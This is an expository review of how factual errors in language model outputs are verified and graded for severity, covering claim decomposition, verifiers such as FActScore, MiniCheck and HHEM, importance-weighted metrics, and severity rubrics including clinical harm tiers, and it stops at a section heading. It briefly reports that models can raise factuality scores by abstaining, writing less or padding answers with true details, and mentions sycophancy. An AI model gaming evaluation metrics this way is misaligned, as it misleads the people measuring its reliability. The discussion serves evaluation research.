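# Grading the Severity of Factual Errors in Language Model Outputs

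## What factuality verification is and how verifiers work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Factuality verification means checking a model's answer, or a single claim in it, against evidence. A verifier is the system that does this checking, and it is usually a language model too. Developers use verifiers to measure how often a model is wrong, to choose the best of several answers to show a user, and to train models to make fewer mistakes.

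People can do this work, but it is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid about $4 to have one short machine-written biography checked. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, spent about $7.50 per claim. They took 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were false. That rate is a poor guide to how current models answer ordinary questions, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the questions concern rumours. The more useful finding is that an average answer contained eleven claims to check.

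### Truth and faithfulness to a text

An answer is factual when it is true, and faithful when it agrees with a supplied text, such as an article to summarise. An answer can have either property without the other. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting unfaithful answers, gives the example of a source text that wrongly names Berlin as the capital of France. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and one that corrects it to Paris is true but unfaithful.

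A model can also be wrong while staying consistent with everything in its training data. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which answers that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That answer became false once Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the word for conflicts with either world knowledge or the input. Bang and colleagues reserve it for text that departs from the input or the training data because, they argue, judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to define.

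In practice, factuality and faithfulness overlap more than their definitions suggest. A verifier cannot check a claim against the world directly, so it judges whether some page supports the claim. Factuality verification is therefore in effect a faithfulness check against trusted evidence, and any error in that evidence carries over into the verdict. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures support by a chosen knowledge source, in their case Wikipedia, rather than global truth. Niwa and colleagues accept evidence only from a list of 1,397 vetted web domains. They also date every label, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

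### The decompose, retrieve and judge pipeline

Most verifiers of long answers work the same way. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. The verifier then finds evidence for each claim and judges the claim against it. A rule combines these judgements into a result for the whole answer.

Splitting comes first because even one sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Doing it well is harder than cutting at commas. Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactLens*, a benchmark for this step, list the ways it goes wrong:

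- A piece may still hold two facts, as when one claim gives both the date and the place of the founding of the International Olympic Committee.
- A piece may lose its context. "The school's nickname is Bearcats" is uncheckable once the sentence naming the school has gone.
- The splitting model may quietly repair an error. Given a sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, it may write that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, and the mistake disappears before anyone checks it.
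- A fact may drop out altogether, or appear several times and so weigh more than it should.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its splitting model copy claims word for word so that it doesn't silently correct errors, but copying doesn't restore context lost in the split. Niwa and colleagues' splitting model instead replaces pronouns with names, restores missing dates and causes, and then checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify.

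Retrieval can be as simple as looking up passages in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues had a model write a keyword query for each claim, sent it to a web search engine, and kept up to ten pages from their vetted domains. Other systems search repeatedly. Of the four methods that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies to machine-written summaries, one runs up to five rounds of Google searches per claim. Another skips the search whenever its confidence in a claim exceeds 0.995, which saves money but relies on the model's memory.

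Memory is a weak basis for a verdict, and finding the right evidence is a separate skill from judging a claim against it. Niwa and colleagues tested six models with and without evidence and scored them by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight and on which random guessing earned 0.31. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 from memory alone, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage. When they had to find that passage among the candidate pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, scored highest on that task, at about 0.70.

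In the judging step, the verifier usually assigns each claim a label from a short list. Niwa and colleagues use three labels: Supported, Refuted, and NotEnoughInfo, which is for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. In their data, one model answered that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. This claim was labeled Refuted because a page from the vetted domains stated that the service is free. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable, non-factual) but counts only supported claims as successes, which reduces the scheme to two values.

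A verifier that sees a claim inside its original answer may treat the surrounding text as evidence. This apparently happened with the open models that Niwa and colleagues tested. When they added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the share of claims that one open model labelled Supported rose from 54% to 93%, although the prompt told it to judge only the target claim. The two commercial models changed little.

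For the last step, Min and colleagues take a plain fraction. For an answer *y*,

f(y) = (atomic claims in y that the source supports) / (all atomic claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3% on biographies in 2023, and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. The formula gives every claim equal weight. It also leaves out abstentions, answers in which the model says it does not know, so a model can raise its score by staying silent on hard cases or by writing less.

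A stricter rule counts the whole text as false if any piece of it is false, and Mitra and colleagues combine their labels this way. Under this rule, two biographies shown by Min and colleagues both score zero, even though 66.7% of the claims are supported in one and only 10% in the other.

AI companies use much the same pipeline. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in a response. Another instance of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, browsed the web and marked each one true, false or unsure.

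### Generative and discriminative verifiers

Verifiers come in two kinds, which differ in how they output a verdict. A generative verifier takes a prompt containing the claim and perhaps some evidence, then writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Examples are OpenAI's o3 grader and the automatic version of FActScore, in which a language model reads retrieved passages and an atomic claim followed by the question "True or False?".

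A discriminative verifier takes a text or a pair of texts and uses a trained output layer to produce a class or a number instead of a written verdict. Two small discriminative verifiers, MiniCheck and HHEM, recur in the literature as points of comparison.

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) try to cut the cost of checking. They calculate that a biography of 110 to 150 words, with 26 to 41 atomic claims and five documents per claim, needs 130 to 205 checks. Their best model has 770 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot. It reads one document and one claim and returns a score, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates supported claims from unsupported ones. When there are several documents, a claim counts as supported if any one of them supports it.

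Much of MiniCheck's training data is synthetic. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact of a claim follows only from two sentences combined, then rewrote them without one of those sentences so that they no longer supported the claim. Training on these pairs teaches the model to check that a document supports every fact in a claim. On a benchmark built from ten datasets, MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. It checked whole sentences without splitting them into atomic claims, so decomposition, though common, is not essential.

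HHEM, from Vectara, works on the same principle. It takes a source text and a text to check, and returns a number from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). For the source about Berlin and the answer about Paris, the open version returns 0.01. It uses less than 600 megabytes of memory and reads 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents this speed as a main advantage over using a large language model to judge the text.

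Critics regularly cite a weakness in each kind of verifier. Huang, Yang and Arase (2026) argue in *DiVA* that generative verifiers can search for evidence but give coarse verdicts, while discriminative verifiers score finely but lack outside knowledge and so rely on superficial statistical cues. A generative verifier can still give a score from 1 to 10 if prompted, but according to Huang and colleagues it has had little training in what the numbers should mean. MiniCheck, a discriminative verifier, does well when given the right document but cannot search for one. These weaknesses therefore come from how each kind is usually built, and designers can combine the two, as DiVA does by placing a searching language model in front of a trained scoring layer.

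### General and multi-hop questions

The amount of searching a verifier must do depends on the question. A general question, also known as a single-hop question, can be answered with one fact. Huang and colleagues give the example of naming the Roman god of the underworld who is also called Orcus or Pluto. One good search finds the answer, Dis Pater.

A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts. Another example asks for the famous bridge in the city where the composer of the opera *La costanza trionfante degl'amori e de gl'odii* was born. The verifier has to establish that Vivaldi wrote the opera, that he was born in Venice, and that the famous bridge there is the Rialto. It cannot write the second search query until it has the result of the first. Splitting the answer does not help, because the chain is in the question and the answer, "Ponte di Rialto", cannot be split further. A generative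 verifier working from memory mistakenly placed Florence's Ponte Vecchio in Venice and ranked it first among three candidate answers.

### What training does with a verdict

The simplest way to use a verifier's output is to have a model write several answers and pick the one with the highest score, which requires no training. Developers can also use the scores to train the model.

In preference optimisation, the developer pairs a preferred answer with a dispreferred answer to the same question, then trains the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A verifier can supply these pairs by scoring candidate answers. Only the order within each pair is strictly necessary, but a binary label cannot rank two wrong answers.

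In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that receive higher rewards. The verifier's output can serve as that reward. OpenAI did something similar for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user. It scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

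### Two senses of "fine-grained"

Researchers use "fine-grained" to describe verification in two senses. Some mean that the verifier judges smaller pieces of text. *FActScore* and *FactLens* both use the term this way, and both give each piece one of two labels for support or truth. Others mean that each judgement has more levels, so that a verdict can express how bad an error is. A severity score is fine-grained in this second sense. The two senses are easy to confuse, even in research papers. Huang and colleagues, for example, cite *FactLens* to support their complaint that existing verifiers cannot express the severity of an error.

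Earlier researchers had added a label for partially supported sentences. Min and colleagues thought this label was subjective and likely to make annotators disagree, so they split the text into smaller claims instead. This works when a sentence mixes true and false claims, but not when the error is within a single claim. In their data, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been named the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. It also credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in *Cleopatra* (1934) that neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions. Both claims received the label Not-supported, and splitting them further would not distinguish the two errors.

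A score between 0 and 1 does not necessarily measure severity either. Vectara describes the output of the original HHEM as a probability, so a low score means that support is probably missing, whether the error is trivial or grave. Scores can also be low when nothing is wrong. The later open version gives "I am in United States" only 0.65 when the source text is "I am in California", even though the second statement fully supports the first.

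A grader can also combine the two refinements. To check GPT-5 on prompts typical of real conversations, OpenAI used a grader that extracts individual claims and separates major errors from minor ones. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on the correctness of 75% of claims, but this figure does not measure agreement on whether an error was major or minor.

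## What a binary label leaves out of an evaluation

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and fail on the same 20. Model A's errors are near misses, such as dating a treaty one year too early or putting a museum in the neighbouring town. Model B's errors are fabrications, such as a treaty that nobody signed or a museum that does not exist. A verifier that returns binary labels gives both models the same label on every question. Both therefore have an accuracy of 0.80, and no other statistic computed from the labels alone can distinguish them.

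A graded scale can distinguish models that a binary label scores the same. Suppose models A and B each get 20 of 100 answers wrong, but A's errors are all near misses and B's are all fabrications. A binary label gives both models an error rate of 20%. If a grader instead scores answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated), and gives each near miss 0.5, average severity is 20 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.1 for model A and 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8 for model B. The eightfold gap depends on the choice of numbers, but any scale that scores fabrications higher than near misses will rank the models the same way.

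Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, looked for this pattern in real models. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 models with publicly available weights, and had other models score each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. People rated a sample of the answers as a check. Wang then summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b describes how quickly that number falls as m rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were each wrong on 58.6% of the questions, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. Each extra point of severity therefore cuts the number of errors about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13-fold for Ministral-14B. Among the 210 pairs of models, Wang counted 85 with error rates within five percentage points of each other and clearly different values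 of b. That count uses scores based on human ratings, and it was 31 with model judges alone.

The slope b is a fragile measure, though. Wang fits it only to errors above a cut-off that differs from model to model. The cut-off is 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so their slopes describe different ranges of the severity scale. On a coarser scale with five severity levels, the ranking of models by slope also had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original ranking.

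Wang used a simpler test that doesn't need the formula, counting the errors that scored 3 or more and comparing models with similar error rates. In 58 pairs of models, the counts differed by more than chance would explain. This is better evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are, although the severity scores are noisy. Agreement between two model judges was only 0.37 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

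### What a fraction of supported claims adds

When a claim is long, a single label also doesn't show where the error is. Mitra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge 733 complex claims that came with evidence, first whole and then piece by piece. In the piecewise check, they counted a claim as false if any piece was false. This check helped more on claims with more pieces. Both methods produced one binary label per claim, so the gain came from examining smaller pieces, not from using finer grades.

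FActScore gives more detail than a single binary label by reporting the fraction of an answer's claims that are supported. This fraction shows how much of the answer is wrong, but not how bad the errors are. For example, a biography of Marie Curie with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, whether the false claim is that she was born in Kraków instead of Warsaw or that she was a composer by profession.

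The fraction doesn't account for the importance of a claim or the size of an error. A reader who wants to know who Curie was needs her profession more than her birthplace. The biography says she was born in Kraków, which is at least in Poland, like her actual birthplace, Warsaw, but the score would be the same if it had said Buenos Aires.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind their formula: every fact has equal weight, nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and the source does not contradict itself. They explain why biographies and Wikipedia suit the last two assumptions, but support the first only by citing earlier guidelines on evaluating summaries.

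### How length hides the main error

One false claim among *n* lowers the fraction of true claims by 1/*n*, which is 10 percentage points in a ten-claim answer and 2.5 in a forty-claim answer. A model that gets the main point wrong can therefore recover most of the lost score by adding true details that nobody asked for.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this effect using 6,733 queries from six datasets. Some queries had a single right answer and others were open-ended, such as a request for a biography. GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph and then rewrote the answer twice, changing as little as possible. One rewrite left out the most important piece of information, and the other falsified it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the normal answer opens by calling him a leader of the Apache. The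 falsified version calls him a leader of the Sioux but leaves the rest of the paragraph unchanged, including a later mention of the Apache.

The table shows the average share of claims that are supported, first among all claims (the FActScore method) and then among only those that GPT-4o labelled "vital" to the query.

| | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer queries, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
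| Single-answer queries, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended queries, all claims | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended queries, vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

The ordinary score is the fraction of an answer's claims that are true. Falsifying the answer to a single-answer query lowered this score by only six points, close to the 4.5 points expected from one false claim in a paragraph of about 22. The position of the error also matters. The score was around 60% over just the opening claims of the falsified answers, and it rose as later claims, most of them true, were included. Removing the key fact did not lower the score, because the score covers only the claims that an answer makes.

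### Weighting claims by importance

The vital rows of the table come from VITAL, the set of measures that Wanner and colleagues propose. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important according to how directly it addresses the query, whether or not the claim is true, so the weight measures relevance. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are supported. This works well on single-answer queries, where the score falls by 24 points when the key fact is wrong, four times the fall in the ordinary fraction.

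On open-ended queries the drop is only seven points, compared with five for the ordinary fraction. GPT-4o labelled 11 of 29 claims as vital in the open-ended answers, compared with 4 of 22 in the single-answer ones, so one vital error is again only one among many claims. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their achievements or birthplace.

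A stricter version of VITAL flags the whole answer if any vital claim lacks support. It flagged 90% of the falsified single-answer responses, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. In a pool with equal numbers of both, about a third of the flagged answers would be unaltered. Some of those flags may be correct, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but a flag is weak evidence that the main point is wrong.

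To catch omissions, Wanner and colleagues add a recall measure, the share of vital facts from reference documents that appear in the answer. On single-answer queries, recall fell from 52% to 27% when the key fact was missing. None of these measures reflects the size of an error. If the question is how many planets the solar system has, "nine" and "ninety" each count as one unsupported vital claim.

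Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, develop the recall side. They gather documents about a question, extract the facts, and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (*r*) and for salience (*s*), meaning how central the fact is to the topic. With both ratings counting equally, the importance of a fact is

importance = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4

and weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers divided by the total importance of all the facts. Suppose three facts have importance 2, 1 and 0.5, and an answer covers only the last two. Ordinary recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and weighted recall is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43.

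These weights penalise an answer for omitting important facts, but they don't apply to false claims. An answer that omits a birthplace and one that invents it lose the same amount of recall. Only their precision scores can differ, and precision counts every claim equally. The relevance and salience ratings may also be hard to distinguish in practice, because the instructions to the model define salience as importance for answering the query, which is close to the definition of relevance.

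The measure also depends heavily on the documents retrieved as evidence. Jafari and colleagues asked six models for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore dataset and measured precision between 6% and 14%. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies of the same people in 2023. The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse, so the retrieved documents probably lacked many true facts.

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases a claim's importance on what other models mention. Its motivating example is a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but puts their population above 18 million, when the right figure is above 19 million. This claim is counted as false, though strictly speaking it is true. Another answer names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one of its four claims marked false, so the ordinary fraction of correct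 claims is 0.75 for both.

To separate such answers, three strong models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus, also answer the question. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models make it, 3 if two do, and 2 if only one does. Weighted precision is the total weight of the true claims divided by that of all claims.

This weight measures how conventional a claim is. That is a reasonable stand-in for importance when the claim is true, but it works badly for false claims because three good models will seldom make the same one. Ning and colleagues don't give a weight for a claim that none of the three models makes. If the series continues down to 1, a biography with nine true claims of weight 4 and one false claim about the person's profession scores 36/37, or 0.97, compared with 0.9 under equal weights. A false claim could instead take the weight of the true claim it replaces, but the paper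 doesn't describe this step.

Ning and colleagues combined weighted precision and weighted recall into one score, which had a correlation of 0.70 with two people's ratings on 50 questions. They do not report the correlation for an unweighted score, so the result does not show that the weights helped.

A more recent measure also separates false statements from omissions. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, present GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a list of about 15 checks, which people have reviewed, in three tiers of importance. The tiers contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score. A model judge marks each check as met, partially met, missing or contradicted, and the score for a tier is

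s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in that order. If an answer meets nine checks and misses the tenth, the tier score is 9/10 = 0.9. If it contradicts the tenth instead, the score is (9 − 2)/(9 + 2) = 0.64.

Of these measures, GAMUT comes closest to grading severity. It accounts for importance, penalizes a false statement more than an omission, and gives half credit for an imprecise answer, such as one that names a plant's genus correctly but not its species. However, all contradictions within a tier receive the same penalty, whether they are off by a year or entirely made up, and a false statement that bears on none of the checks receives no penalty.

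### The case for binary labels

Binary labels take little work to collect, and their meaning is clear because the source either supports the claim or does not. Annotators can apply them without deciding what makes one error worse than another. Min and colleagues had two people label the same claims for a tenth of their data, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model had written the text.

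People and models have to make harder judgements when they grade importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, two models used the same written rules to grade 613 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral, and they disagreed on 15%. For another 158 facts that already had a grade, a new grade matched the old one only 72% of the time. The two models' 85% agreement is not far below what Min and colleagues found, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The 72% match suggests that an importance grade depends a good deal on who assigns it and how.

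Chen and colleagues defend binary checks by arguing that model judges apply them more consistently than they grade whole answers. Their results fit this view. The judges Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 14 models identically, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points. But these judges chose among four verdicts for every check, so the consistency may come from asking narrow questions rather than from allowing only two answers.

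*Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (2026) uses a model to give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score from 1 to 10, in order to penalise answers that sound right but get a key name or date wrong. The verdict matched human judgement on 91 of 100 samples. That is a good result for a simple method, but it covers only the binary judge, so it does not show that a ten-point scale would have done worse.

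Some mistakes in binary evaluation come from poor evidence, and a finer scale does not fix them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a binary judge compared 624 answers with lists of reference answers. It wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. Graded scores based on the references alone were also too low. On 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to human annotators, model judges that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

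## How the severity of a factual error is defined

A severity scale needs a rule for deciding which of two errors is worse. Researchers have used at least four such rules, based on how far a claim is from the truth, how much it damages the reader's understanding, how firmly the model asserts it, and how much harm it could do. These rules often rank errors differently. A useful test case is a model that misreads a prescription for 50 mg of a drug as 500 mg.

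### Distance from the truth

Professional fact-checkers have long graded politicians' statements on scales with more than two levels. In *FACT5*, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025) turned such grades into a test set for automated fact-checkers. They collected 150 statements that PolitiFact, Snopes, The Washington Post and CNN had checked, and mapped each outlet's verdict to one of five classes, whose definitions follow PolitiFact's.

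| Class | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | Accurate, and nothing significant is missing |
| Mostly True | 4 | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | 3 | Partly accurate, but omits important details or distorts the context |
| Mostly False | 2 | Has some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
| False | 1 | Not accurate |

Ron DeSantis's claim that Nikki Haley had spent 100% of her money attacking him is Mostly True. Joe Biden's claim that 55 of America's biggest companies made $40 billion in 2020 and paid no federal income tax is False.

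Numbering the classes lets evaluators penalise a fact-checking system by the square of its distance from the right class. The penalty for rating a False statement Mostly False is (2 − 1)² = 1 point, while the penalty for rating it Mostly True is (4 − 1)² = 9 points.

The scale makes its finest distinctions among partly true statements. Its three middle classes mostly describe missing context, which suits political speech, but every plainly inaccurate claim goes in the bottom class. PolitiFact has a sixth class, Pants on Fire, for inaccurate claims that are also ridiculous, but Chowdhury and colleagues merge it into False. A near miss and a fabrication can therefore get the same grade. For example, if the right dose is 50 mg, "60 mg" and "500 mg" would both be graded False.

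A numerical formula can measure how wrong a dose is, but the result depends on the formula. If the correct dose is 50 mg, an answer of 500 mg is off by 450 mg and an answer of 5 mg is off by only 45 mg, yet both are off by a factor of ten. Neither subtraction nor a ratio works for a wrong name or profession.

### Damage to the reader's understanding

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, grade an error by what it does to the reader's picture of a scene. Vision-language models take images as well as text, and these researchers wanted to train them to avoid serious errors first, with a method called HSA-DPO. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4V grade every sentence of a response:

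- **No error (0).**
- **Minor (1):** a small detail is wrong, and the overall picture hardly changes.
- **Moderate (2):** a noticeable detail is wrong, but the reader still understands the scene.
- **Major (3):** a serious error or an invented element fundamentally changes the reader's understanding.

Their standard example is that describing an object that isn't there is worse than giving a real object the wrong colour.

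This rule works for names and events as well as numbers, whereas a distance formula works only for numbers. However, the grade depends on what the reader wanted to know. Calling a blue car red is a minor error in a description of a busy street, but a major one if the reader asked which car caused the accident. The rubric also does not always grade fabrications as the most severe errors. An invented pigeon in the background of the same street barely affects the reader's understanding of the scene.

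### Firmness of an unsupported assertion

Some errors have no true value to measure against. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated images in which the thing a prompt asks about is missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name. Any name a model gives is then unsupported, and no name is closer to the truth than another. GPT-4o-mini then scored each response from 1 to 5 for how confident and specific the unsupported content was.

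In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 800 images and reworded the levels.

| Level | Response | Example for an unreadable badge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses, or says the target is absent or unreadable | "the name is unreadable" |
| 2 | Reports something else that is visible | Reads the word "SECURITY" but gives no name |
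| 3 | Makes a tentative claim | "maybe it says John" |
| 4 | Makes a confident, specific claim | "the name is Smith" |
| 5 | Adds invented details to a confident claim | "JORDAN written in white capital letters" |

Levels 3 to 5 count as hallucinations. The judge receives the prompt and the response but not the image, so the score depends only on wording.

Wording matters because a hedge warns the reader to check, but the scale does not account for what the claim is about. A confident wrong name on a visitor's badge scores 4, and so would a confident wrong blood group on a hospital wristband. The method also relies on the judge knowing in advance that no answer is available. On ordinary questions, a true answer can be as firm and detailed as a false one, so a verifier would have to establish that the claim is false before grading its firmness.

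### Possible harm

Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, grade inventions by what could happen if someone acted on them. They gave four models images of 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India, three times each, and had the models fill in a structured record. Every invented entry falls into one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1, medications:** an invented drug, or a wrong active ingredient for a real one. This can directly harm a patient.
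- **Tier 2, clinical values:** an invented diagnosis, symptom or laboratory test, for example. This can mislead a clinician.
- **Tier 3, administrative details:** invented information about the prescriber or the clinic, for example. This is wrong but not dangerous.

They report a count for each tier instead of one blended rate because inventions in different tiers have different consequences, and because readers cannot tell from a rate alone whether it is based on a handful of events or hundreds. They still print their older blended rate for comparison, labelled as superseded.

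| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 1,771 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 1,837 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 2,211 |

The counts support their decision. GPT-5.6 has the second-lowest total number of inventions but the most in the dangerous tier. Claude Opus 5 has the highest total, largely because it invented many administrative details.

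The tiers are still only a rough guide to harm because they depend on which field is wrong, not on the injury that might follow, so an invented vitamin and an invented opioid both belong to tier 1. Most tier 1 events were wrong active ingredients, which the models had to supply from memory because prescriptions usually give only a brand name.

Medical researchers can also grade the harm to the patient. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five classes from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Severe harm includes outcomes that require life-saving treatment or cause major permanent damage. Clinicians used these classes to grade harmful next steps in patient care that the researchers had planted in the models' prompts.

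*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) extends the idea to advice that a model leaves out. The study took 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm from omitting or taking the action, respectively, and 7 and 3 mean mild harm. Ratings of 4 to 6 carry no harm grade.

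Raters sometimes disagree on severity, so the rule for settling disagreements affects the results. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), agreement on harm severity was only fair. Wu and colleagues classify an error as severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise downgrade it to moderate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* keeps the more severe of two conflicting labels. An error that some doctors rate moderate and others severe is therefore moderate under the first rule and severe under the second, although both studies draw on WHO definitions.

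### One wrong dose under four definitions

Suppose a model describes a 50 mg prescription but gives the dose as 500 mg. It also invents an address for the clinic, including a street number and the colour of the lettering. The table applies each rubric to both errors.

| Definition | "500 mg" instead of 50 mg | Invented clinic address |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth (Chowdhury and colleagues) | False, the worst of five classes | False, the worst of five classes |
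| Damage to understanding (Xiao and colleagues) | Moderate or major, 2 or 3 out of 3 | Minor, 1 out of 3 |
| Firmness of assertion (Jiang and colleagues) | Level 4 out of 5 | Level 5 out of 5 |
| Possible harm (Somil and colleagues) | No tier | Tier 3, not dangerous |
| Possible harm (WHO classes) | Anything from none to death, depending on the drug | None, in most cases |

The wrong address and the wrong dose are equally severe when judged by distance from the truth. The address is worse when judged by firmness, because the model embellished it. The dose is worse when judged by damage to understanding, though how much worse depends on whether the user wanted a general description or asked specifically about the dose.

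The harm rubrics disagree with each other. A tenfold overdose can kill if the drug has a narrow safety margin but may do little otherwise, so a clinician must know the drug and the patient to assign a WHO class. Somil and colleagues name a dose of 50 read as 500 as an example of a dangerous mistake, but their tiers cover only inventions. A misread entry for a real drug instead lowers a model's correctness score. Medicine entries are marked only right or wrong, so reading 50 mg as 60 mg would lower the score as much as reading it as 500 mg.

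Small changes in the answer affect the grades differently. If the model had written "possibly 500 mg, but please check", the firmness level would fall from 4 to 3 and the distance from the truth would stay the same. The possible harm might also fall, but only if the user checked. If the model had written 5 mg instead, the firmness level would still be 4, but the danger would be an underdose.

The right definition of the four depends on how the scores will be used. A developer who wants to stop a model from bluffing can grade errors by how firmly the model states them, but a hospital needs to grade them by the harm they could cause. Because studies define severity differently, their scores can't be compared as if they measured the same quantity.

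### Probability, importance and share

Severity is separate from the probability that a claim is false. A verifier might be 95% sure that a treaty's date is wrong by one year, and only 30% sure that a dose is wrong by a factor of ten. If the date error has a severity of 1 and the dose error a severity of 3, the expected severities are

0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and 0.30 × 3 = 0.90.

The two claims look almost equally worrying, but for opposite reasons. A user would want to see both numbers, because they should look up the dose but correct the date. Firmness is separate from both numbers and describes how sure the answering model sounds, whatever the verifier believes.

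Importance is also separate from severity, since the dose in a prescription matters just as much whether the model gets it slightly or wildly wrong. Professional translators separate the two in a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). According to the MQM tutorial *Preliminary Stage*, a project manager sets a weight for each type of error and a multiplier for each level of severity, and the penalty for an error is the product of the two. Importance and severity are harder to separate for omissions, because the whole item is missing. When Wu and colleagues rate the harm of omitting a test, they are also rating how important the test is.

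A grade for a long statement can also mix severity with the share of claims that are false. If a politician's sentence contains one true claim and one false claim, "Half True" may mean only that half of the claims are true. Chowdhury and colleagues' system partly avoids this by grading each atomic claim before the whole statement, but it uses the same five classes for both.

### How many minor errors equal a major one

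The exact numbers on a severity scale don't affect how it ranks errors, but they matter when someone adds or averages them, because they then determine how many small errors are as bad as one large error.

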